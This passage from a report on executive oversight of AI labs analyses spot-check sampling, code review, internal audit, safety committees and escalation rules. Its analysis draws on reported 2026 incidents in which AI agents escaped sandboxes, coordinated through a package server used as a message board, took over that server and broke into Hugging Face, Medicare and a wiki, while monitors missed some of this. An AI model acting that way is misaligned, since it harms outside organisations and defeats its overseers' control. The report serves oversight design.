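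| OpenAI: employees' emails about monitoring | Executives overrode a warning | Moderate. Reporters saw messages, but the executives are unnamed and their reasoning is unknown |
| OpenAI: earlier warnings to executives and the board | Possibly an override | Weak. The sources are unnamed, and most of the concerns were about spying and leaks |
| Medicare: 19 June to 12 August | Nobody produced a warning | Strong. OpenAI found the breach only in a later review |
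| Medicare: 12 August to 10 September | People at OpenAI did not understand the warning, or did not pass it up | Strong on the dates, moderate on the reason, which comes from Kwon |
| Medicare: 10 to 19 September, inside the Australian government | Staff were slow to pass the warning up | Strong. The government's own emails record it |
| Anthropic: tests in an outside environment | Nobody produced a warning | Strong. Anthropic admits that its monitoring missed these evaluations |
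| Google and Meta | Probably nobody produced a warning | Weak. One sentence in a newspaper report |

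## Whether an executive can supervise technical work on this scale

Rickover and Grove both thought leaders should look at the work itself, though they disagreed about how much of it. The people they supervised produced work at human speed, so a determined leader could read a fair share of it. By 2026, a single AI company had tens of thousands of AI agents working at any moment, and people read very little of what they did. An executive can still find faults by inspecting the work, but mainly when the faults are common or somebody knows roughly where to look.

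### What a hundred spot checks can find

Suppose a share *q* of a company's work items, such as transcripts, network settings and code changes, is flawed. If an executive picks *k* items at random, the chance that all are sound is (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance of drawing at least one flawed item is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With 100 picks, that chance is 63% if one item in 100 is flawed, but only 1% if one in 10,000 is.

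The executive also has to recognise the flaw. If that happens with probability *r* each time, the chance of finding at least one flaw falls to 1 − (1 − *rq*)ᵏ. The last two columns assume that the executive recognises half of the flaws.

| Share of items flawed | Chance that 100 checks draw one | Chance that the executive also recognises one | Checks needed for a 90% chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|
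| 1 in 100 | 63% | 39% | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 46,000 |

At five minutes each, 46,000 checks would take about two years of full-time work. A light check can miss even common faults. In the invented case of the forgotten network exception, three of the 400 runs had reached the build server, and a manager who read one log in twenty would have had a 14% chance of seeing at least one of them.

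The formula also overestimates the chance that a reviewer will recognize a flaw, because it counts every flawed item as a fresh chance to notice. A reviewer who doesn't know what a kind of flaw looks like will miss every example of it. If there is a 50% chance that the reviewer knows what it looks like, the chance of finding it can't exceed 50%, however many items they read. OpenAI's on-call staff had this problem on 27 June, when they found the agents' message board but still advised that the evaluation could continue.

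A company can estimate *r* by planting known faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses a proposal of this kind called oversight red-teaming. Staff would direct an AI system to subvert the research process, for example by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the usual checks catch it.

Serious faults can be far rarer than one in 10,000. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation, one more than it first disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One dated from January, and nobody found it until August. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 76 million for an even chance of finding one of the four.

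But the same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so a search that started with that partner's work would have been much shorter. Risk-based sampling means checking most where faults are most likely. In a hypothetical collection of a million transcripts, 100 are flawed, and hacking tests with network access account for 10,000 of the transcripts and 80 of the flawed ones. An executive who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random from the whole collection has a 1% chance of drawing a flawed one, compared with 55% if all 100 come from the hacking tests. If the executive recognises only half of the flaws, the chance of finding one in the hacking tests drops to 33%, which is still far higher than the chance from a random check of the same size across the whole collection.

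The other 20 flaws then get no attention, so some random checks are still worth keeping. Risk-based sampling also depends on someone's judgment of where the danger is. Anthropic had examined its training environments closely that spring, but the break-ins happened in evaluations.

Bodkin and colleagues avoid the problem of rare faults by checking how well people understand a sample of the work. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. The researchers have to explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail, without an AI model supplying the answers. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can. If teams would fail on a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same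 chance takes 90 audits.

A few checks can reveal a general loss of understanding because it shows up in many places, whereas a hole in a sandbox may exist in only one. An executive could use the same method informally by asking a team to explain its work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits have no real-world record yet, and a team that understands its work can still make a dangerous mistake.

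### What people still read

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. Anthropic calculated the share from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company itself is cautious about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

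In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software does nearly all the checking. An online monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person after further automated review.

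Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If so, it covers between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one or two million through this channel. A single employee could read 50 transcripts in a week, but relies on software to pick the right 50 from the 100,000 flagged, which puts another layer between the work and the executive. Engineers also see some of what their own agents do, but nobody outside the company knows how closely they look.

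When Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents, it would have caught about a third of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, which Bodkin and colleagues quote as a sign that researchers are losing ownership of their work.

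The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from a mid-sized software firm that doesn't build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the firm, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The executive chose to measure output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

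Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company mostly used software to handle the extra review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
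| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which ones did.

Code quality didn't obviously suffer, and developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after the company merged an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The firm was unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. After allowing for trends that affected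 everyone, the researchers' main estimate of the gain within each developer's own work was 1.46 times, not two. The review figures describe what happened at one company and don't prove that AI caused all of it.

The choice of measure matters most for executives. The chief technology officer followed merged pull requests, and by that measure the programme was a success. The count did not show that a third of the changes no longer had a human reader. The officer could have asked for the share of code that people reviewed, as He and colleagues recommend. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

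*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads, who described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some used AI to decide what deserved their attention. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, human reviewers wrote about 64% fewer comments per line on AI-assisted changes in mid-2026 than on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Comments on changes with no detected AI use fell by 54%, so AI authorship alone can't explain the decline. The share of those changes that got a human review stayed at around 80%, which suggests that people were still opening the changes but commenting less.

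Even well-informed leaders can find it hard to judge how fast their own company is moving. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff, examined its internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" development had sped up.

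### Whether technical leaders see more

If executives can read only a tiny sample of the work, it matters more that they understand what they read. The best-known research on expert leaders concerns hospitals. For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), Amanda Goodall traced the careers of the 300 chief executives who ran the 100 highest-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care). In VoxEU's *Should physicians manage hospitals*, she wrote that hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points, or about 25%, higher on the ranking's quality scale than those led by professional managers. The gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, and in the cancer group it remained after she adjusted for the number of beds.

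Goodall compared hospitals at a single point in time, so her data can't show whether doctors made the hospitals better or better hospitals attracted doctors. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, doctors have run the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic since their founding about a century ago, so nobody can separate the effect of the chief executive there from that of a century of tradition. The association has an interest in the finding but concedes that it doesn't prove doctors lead better. The sample also left out hospitals below the top 100, where a new leader might have the most to improve. The ranking partly reflected a hospital's reputation among specialists, who may favor hospitals run by doctors.

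Later studies had similar findings but don't establish cause. In 2019 Michael Tasi and colleagues compared large American hospital systems, again at a single point in time, and found higher quality ratings where a doctor was in charge but no difference in financial performance.

Sport provides more changes of leader to study, and following a team through several coaches helps researchers separate the coach's effect from the team's. Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald found in 2011 that basketball teams coached by former star players finished about six places higher in the league than teams whose coaches had never played at that level. But teams choose their coaches, and a famous former player can wait for a job at a team that is about to improve.

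Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna's 2015 study of Formula One is more relevant to technology. Across about six decades of races, the most successful team leaders were more likely to have started as drivers or mechanics than as professional managers or engineers with degrees. The useful expertise seems to have been practical knowledge of the core activity, and a technical education was not a substitute for it.

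AI companies already have technically trained leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an AI researcher, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is an experienced programmer. Both companies' agents still broke into other people's systems. Two companies are too few to show that expertise doesn't help, and their leaders' knowledge may have prevented other incidents. But someone who knows how to train a model may have no experience containing one, so a former AI researcher could lack the expertise to judge a question about network exceptions.

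Technical knowledge also fades when people stop using it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs. AI can also bring leaders back to technical work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the 42 managers increased their code output by about 86% after adopting AI tools, the largest rise of any group. Managers who write code again may ask better questions about it, but they also create more code for others to review.

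### How close checking can backfire

Inspection also affects the people whose work the leader inspects. Grove's warning about meddling has a counterpart in economic theory. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. If a chief executive signs whatever the head of safety recommends, the chief executive has formal authority but the head of safety has real authority.

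In their model, a leader and a subordinate each try to find out which of several plans is best. If the leader finds out, the leader picks it and the subordinate's findings make no difference. If only the subordinate finds out, the leader accepts the subordinate's proposal. The subordinate therefore has less reason to investigate when the leader is likely to find the best plan anyway.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Let *E* be the leader's chance of finding the answer and *e* the subordinate's.

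1. The subordinate gains 0.8 if the leader adopts the subordinate's own proposal. This could be satisfaction, reputation or a bonus.
2. That happens only if the subordinate finds the answer and the leader doesn't, which has a probability of *e*(1 − *E*).
3. Investigating costs the subordinate *e*²/2 in effort, so each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last.
4. The subordinate weighs 0.8*e*(1 − *E*) against *e*²/2 and does best by choosing *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*).

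| Leader's chance of finding the answer | Subordinate's chance | Chance that at least one of them finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |

When a leader goes from not investigating to investigating a moderate amount, the chance that anyone finds the answer falls. It doesn't return to its original level until the leader's investigation reaches 75%, and by then the leader is doing most of the subordinate's job. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a leader with too many subordinates to check can benefit from the overload, because it leaves subordinates room to take initiative. This may help explain how Rickover's forty direct reports could work so independently, even though he looked into so much himself.

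The model's numbers depend on its assumptions, and a subordinate who cared only about preventing an accident wouldn't work less carefully because the chief executive was also looking. The leader in the model also repeats the investigation, whereas a leader who asks subordinates to justify their conclusions requires them to do the work before they can answer. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. An executive can use both findings by asking how a team reached its conclusion, then leaving the decision with the team unless its answers are poor.

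### Accidents that no supervisor foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have doubted that even perfect questions were enough to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults in different parts combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to stop it. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several minor faults interacted and the operators misread what was happening.

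Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need to be managed in contradictory ways. Complexity requires people close to the work who are free to improvise, whereas tight coupling requires strict central control because nobody has time to discuss what to do. An executive who inspects the work more closely strengthens central control but may make it harder for those people to improvise.

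A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to manage both. Air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers all had fewer serious accidents than their dangers might suggest. On a carrier the ordinary chain of command applies most of the time, but when aircraft are landing, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. Karl Weick and colleagues later retold the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

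In what researchers call high-reliability organisations, leaders make it worthwhile for people to report small errors and near misses, and they let the person with the relevant expertise decide, rather than trying to inspect everything themselves.

The two schools are hard to test against each other because major accidents are rare. A long safe period could mean that an organisation is well run or that its accident hasn't happened yet. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, which is no more reliable than choosing cases because they were disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan attempted a more demanding test by searching the records of the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found many close calls, including some in which extra safeguards had created new dangers, and concluded that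 Perrow's theory explained the history better. Defenders of high reliability could answer that none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion.

Comparing similar systems under different management would provide more useful evidence. If Perrow is right, two AI companies that run similar agents on similar networks should have similar accident rates whatever their leaders do. The Berkeley group's view implies that a company that rewards near-miss reports should have fewer accidents. For now, AI companies differ so much in how thoroughly they search for incidents that comparing their counts can't show which view is right.

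The Hugging Face break-in began with the kind of unexpected interaction Perrow described, since nobody had designed a package server to carry messages between agents. But it was not tightly coupled for most of its course, because staff had weeks between the first sighting and the break-in, enough time to report it, pause or get a second opinion. High-reliability practices could have helped if the people with authority had the right expertise, but deferring to the on-call staff on 27 June kept the evaluation running.

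AI companies may be reducing the time people have to catch mistakes. When an agent's action passes through an automated monitor in seconds and no person reads the code the agent changes, one fault can spread to many systems before anybody could object. An executive can't solve that problem by inspecting the work, but can decide to keep some steps slow.

### Decisions worth an executive's own time

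Executives should personally inspect only decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and supported by evidence they can understand. If decisions are rare, an executive can examine all of them instead of relying on a sample. If they are hard to reverse, a mistake does much more harm than the delay from inspecting them. If an executive can't follow the case for a decision, their approval adds no scrutiny. The frequencies in the table are rough guesses for a large AI company.

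| Decision | How often it arises | Can the company undo it? | What an executive can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a hacking evaluation with safeguards off in a new environment | A few times a month | Not once an agent is inside someone else's system | Proof that staff tested the seal, and a list of network exceptions |
| Restarting after a containment failure | Rarely | Not if the agents escape again | A timeline, the suspected cause and the views of anyone who disagrees |
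| Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it | Rarely | No | Evaluation results and the tests that staff left out |
| Letting a class of code changes go through without human review | A few times a year | Partly, but lost understanding is slow to rebuild | The share that people now review and what they have caught |
| Approving an individual code change | Thousands of times a week | Usually | Far too much |

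If an executive faced six decisions of the first four kinds in a busy month and spent three hours on each, they would take 18 hours. That is less than a day a week, and much less than Rickover spent on details. The executive would still have time to read a few dozen transcripts chosen from the riskiest work, which are worth reading mainly because they prompt specific questions.

OpenAI's restart of its hacking evaluations on 7 July 2026 belonged in the second row, and the evidence available at the time would probably have fitted on two pages.

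## Whether committees, internal audit and escalation rules keep leaders informed

Executives can inspect only a few decisions themselves and hear about the rest from other people. To keep them informed, companies use formal systems such as safety committees, internal audits, escalation rules and channels for employees to raise concerns. These work best when somebody has already recognised a danger and needs a way to report it. At AI companies, they have worked less well when staff mistook a warning sign for something ordinary or when a team went ahead without asking.

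### Who reports to whom

The three lines model divides risk work among people who take risks, people who advise and challenge them, and auditors who check both. The table applies Schuett's description of the model to an AI company.

| Line | Who they are | What they do | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research, evaluation and infrastructure engineers, and their managers | Run the work and manage its risks | The chief executive |
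| Second | Safety, security and compliance staff | Advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it | The chief executive |
| Third | Internal auditors | Test whether the controls of the first two lines work | The board, usually its audit committee |

Because the chief executive can overrule either of the first two lines, the third line exists so that directors also hear from somebody the chief executive can't overrule.

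Most listed companies use the three lines of defence model, according to Schuett, and it is particularly popular in finance, where its record is mixed. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The lines had become blurred, and the bankers who earned the revenue had more status than the people checking them.

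The first two lines have also moved closer together at OpenAI, where one vice president, Amelia Glaese, is now responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 provides for legal and compliance reviews, security audits and a yearly assessment of the framework. It does not describe an internal audit team that reports to the board.

### One audit, from plan to board report

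In December 2025 a group at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact worked out what such a team might look like. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into five stages: understanding the company, assessing its risks, listing everything the auditors could examine, drawing up a plan, and carrying out and reporting on the audits. At the invented company with the forgotten network exception, an audit of evaluation containment might go like this:

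1. In October the head of internal audit interviews managers. She learns that the company now runs thirty hacking evaluations a year with safeguards off, up from four.
2. She rates an escape from one of these evaluations among the company's five most serious risks.
3. She adds evaluation containment to a list of 45 activities that her team could audit.
4. She proposes twelve audits for the coming year, starting with containment. The board's audit committee approves the plan, so the head of research can't remove an awkward item from it.
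5. In January two auditors and a hired network specialist compare the network rules on all 61 sandboxes with the register of approved exceptions. They find 14 exceptions, five of which nobody approved. The specialist then tries to break out, and reaches the build server from three sandboxes.
6. The head of infrastructure reads the draft report. He can correct facts and has to propose a remedy with a date, but the auditors decide how serious the findings are.
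7. In February the audit committee reads that containment is ineffective, that three sandboxes can reach the build server, and that management has promised to fix this by 15 March. The chief executive receives the same text on the same day.
8. In April the auditors repeat the test on the three sandboxes that failed.

The audit finding goes from the auditors to their head and from her to the committee, so it reaches directors in two transfers. The engineer's warning in the original case took five. If 80% of the content survives each transfer, directors receive 64% of the finding but only 33% of the warning. The auditors also have less reason to soften what they report, because they aren't responsible for a release.

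Even so, this audit would have missed the exception in the original case, because somebody added it in March, after the main tests. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audits containment once a year releases about three models between audits. They consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits as alternatives. A program could compare network rules with the register every night at little cost, but somebody would still have to read the results.

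Gomez and colleagues also compare audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the people and committees who make decisions. The ratings in the table are their judgements. The example questions are adapted to the failures discussed here.

| What the auditors examine | Example question | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its safeguards hold up when people attack them? | Quickly | High | High |
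| The systems around it | Do the sandboxes, logs and alerts work? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop an evaluation, and do warnings reach them? | Slowly | Low | Low |

A governance audit would be the cheapest way to find out whether leaders receive warnings. But it can only test how warnings are supposed to reach them, and the company would still need a containment audit to find the open path to the build server.

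Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head knows the company, and the specialists have skills that few auditors have. The auditors may need logs, code and test results that rivals or spies would also want, so the proposal includes options such as tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits. The proposal is based on auditing standards and reasoning, and Gomez and colleagues do not report a trial at an AI company.

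The invented audit also shows how the limits Schuett concedes could arise. It adds friction because engineers spend part of January answering questions instead of preparing a release. Management could compromise its independence if the chief executive set the head of audit's pay or persuaded her to replace "ineffective" with "needs improvement". The auditors would have missed the route to the build server without the network specialist's skill.

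Research on audits of computer systems is more relevant here than the fraud studies that Schuett also cites. He cites Steinbart and colleagues, who found that such audits can improve information security, and Stoel and colleagues, who identified auditors' technical competence as one influence on audit quality.

A competent auditor might have noticed one weakness at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI deliberately gave many of its research workloads the same login details for the internal package server so that agents could fetch software. Security auditors routinely question shared credentials, and could have questioned these without knowing of any flaw in the server. OpenAI began removing the credentials from new workloads after its agents had used them to take over the server.

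### Committees at three companies

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The board committee above it is the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the same kinds of risk for the European Union.

Both committees remained in place after the reorganisations of 2026. OpenAI described them as active in its August technical report, a month after its safety leadership changed. Below the committees, it is disputed whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team, although the May governance framework lists a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to the framework.

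The committees' scope may have been a bigger problem than their membership. The procedures in the May framework apply to models OpenAI has released and, only in some cases, to models it uses internally. It also concentrates on risks of severe harm, such as an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, and nobody who saw an agent leaving notes in May would have expected a disaster on that scale. The framework therefore gave staff little reason to report the notes to a committee.

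Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to send the board their decision, the underlying report and any feedback from inside or outside the company, so directors could read objections that a summary might have left out. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's conduct could go to a director.

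Jared Kaplan, who took over as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also its chief science officer. He probably understood the technical reports better than a professional risk manager would have, but he was judging work for which he was partly responsible. No officer could have told the board about the break-ins of spring 2026 at the time, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed them.

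Google DeepMind spreads the responsibility more widely. Under its 2025 safety framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, a response plan goes to one or more of three bodies: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at its parent company, Google. Several groups are more likely than one to include someone who sees the problem. But the framework joins the three with "and/or", so it's unclear which of them has to approve the plan, and an engineer with an urgent warning would need to know that.

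### Scores for written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on how much their safety frameworks commit them to, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

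| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall score | From 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
| Governance | Median of 20% |
| Governance, if one company adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion | 75% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Median of 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% |
| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% |

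The gap between 20% and 75% was the largest in any part of the assessment. A company could close much of it without any new science by copying what its competitors already promise. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. OpenAI's later governance framework has similar wording, under which the company "may solicit" outside experts' opinions.

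The scores have weaknesses. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the framework behind the criteria. The assessors gave credit for a written commitment whatever its quality, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. A company with a low score could therefore have good practices that it hasn't published.

A good score does not ensure that leaders are informed, either. Anthropic came first in the assessment, but its models broke into outside systems for months without anyone noticing. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 states that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models have limited outgoing network access. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way through the package server to the internet. The framework also lists employee escalation as a way to detect incidents, yet by early July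 the leaders of incident response had not heard about the agents' message board.

### A test that skipped its approval

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with the authority to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, before the board had given approval, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests in India to *The New York Times* in 2024. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first said that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. If his first statement was an honest mistake, whoever briefed him at Microsoft was also unaware, well over a year after the tests,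 that they had used GPT-4.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee, according to *The Optimist* (2025) by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. The employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Hagey writes that neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the breach during the meeting. In another meeting that winter, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

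Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, rejected the account that she and another former director gave of events at OpenAI. They replied that ChatGPT was a research project based on a model already available for more than eight months. They also pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's dismissal.

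This reply explains why executives might have thought the release too minor to mention, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that they hadn't mentioned it. The review concerned the board's reasons for dismissing Altman, not whether the board had received accurate information. Microsoft confirmed that the test in India lacked approval, so that fact is much better established than what Altman knew about it.

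A committee can block a release only if someone brings it to the committee. A company can make this step harder to skip by using release software that won't send a new model to users until somebody enters a record of approval. Auditors can also compare the list of models in use with the list of approvals, and would have found the Indian test if they had done so that week. Toner did the same check on a small scale when she asked for the documents.

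### OpenAI's new escalation rules

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set out an escalation protocol for misaligned behaviour by its models. Its triggers, such as an attempt to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, are graded by severity. The protocol will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause work, isolate a system, notify an affected company or approve a restart. OpenAI was still developing much of this in August.

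Under a related rule, OpenAI wants the monitors that examine models' written reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, OpenAI staff must now show that an alert is harmless before the work can continue, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. The table applies each rule to the signals OpenAI staff saw before the break-in.

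| Rule | Signal it should have caught | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation triggers | The sighting in late May of a message board and forbidden internet access | The team that saw them might not have reported them |
| Pause unless the alert is a false alarm | The alert of 27 June | Staff might have dismissed it because it came from a hacking evaluation |
| Named teams that have to respond | The takeover of the package server, discovered on 5 July | Alignment staff might also have thought the messages harmless |
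| A named person who approves a restart | The restart of 7 July | That person might have asked only whether staff had repaired the server |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page | None of the known signals | Staff answered the alerts in both June and July |

The pause rule would probably have made the biggest difference. The responders on 27 June had traced the alert to real misuse of the package server, so they could hardly have called it a false alarm. However, OpenAI wrote the rule for its reasoning monitors, and that alert came from a network security tool, so the rule would have helped only if it also covered alerts from that tool.

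OpenAI is still building automatic shutdown, the rule that depends least on anyone's judgement. It would help if a responder slept through an alert, but the responders in June were awake and decided that the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI has since tested its monitors on a replay of the incident. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours before it began. The break-in began early on 11 July, so a warning about 30 hours earlier would have come on 9 July. By then, agents had been able to reach the internet for more than a day. Even if deciding what to do had taken an hour, there would still have been more than enough time to stop the agents before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

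### Deadlines for telling the public

On 16 September OpenAI added rules for disclosing misalignment. Any employee may flag a case, which safety and alignment staff then review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

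These rules can also keep executives informed, because somebody has to investigate each case and write an account of it before the deadline. One of the first six cases OpenAI published was the use of the package server as a message board. If the team that saw it had flagged it on 26 May, OpenAI had started counting that day, and the case had needed only a minor investigation, the deadline would have been 11 June, a month before the break-in. People at Hugging Face could then have read that OpenAI's agents were finding their own ways to communicate.

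The fixed deadlines don't cover the most serious cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that OpenAI set no timetable for complex investigations, which include many cases that affect other organisations. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this slower track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably would have too. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish details of a security flaw before its owner has fixed it, but they don't explain why there is no deadline for telling the owner.

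OpenAI introduced the rules after criticism over a case its leaders had known about, in which its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the hijacking and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that OpenAI had treated it more like a research finding, whereas Hugging Face had gone through the usual procedure for security incidents.

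How staff classified the wiki episode therefore influenced what happened to it, much as the on-call responder's low severity level did in the invented case. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents happened because models had improved faster than expected and because OpenAI had lacked sufficient security controls. His answer only partly supports the novelty explanation, since the company could have improved its controls without predicting what its models would do.

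### Channels for employees

Employees can also report a concern outside their chain of command. The best evidence on such channels comes from ordinary companies. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through one hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's use of the system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements over three years.

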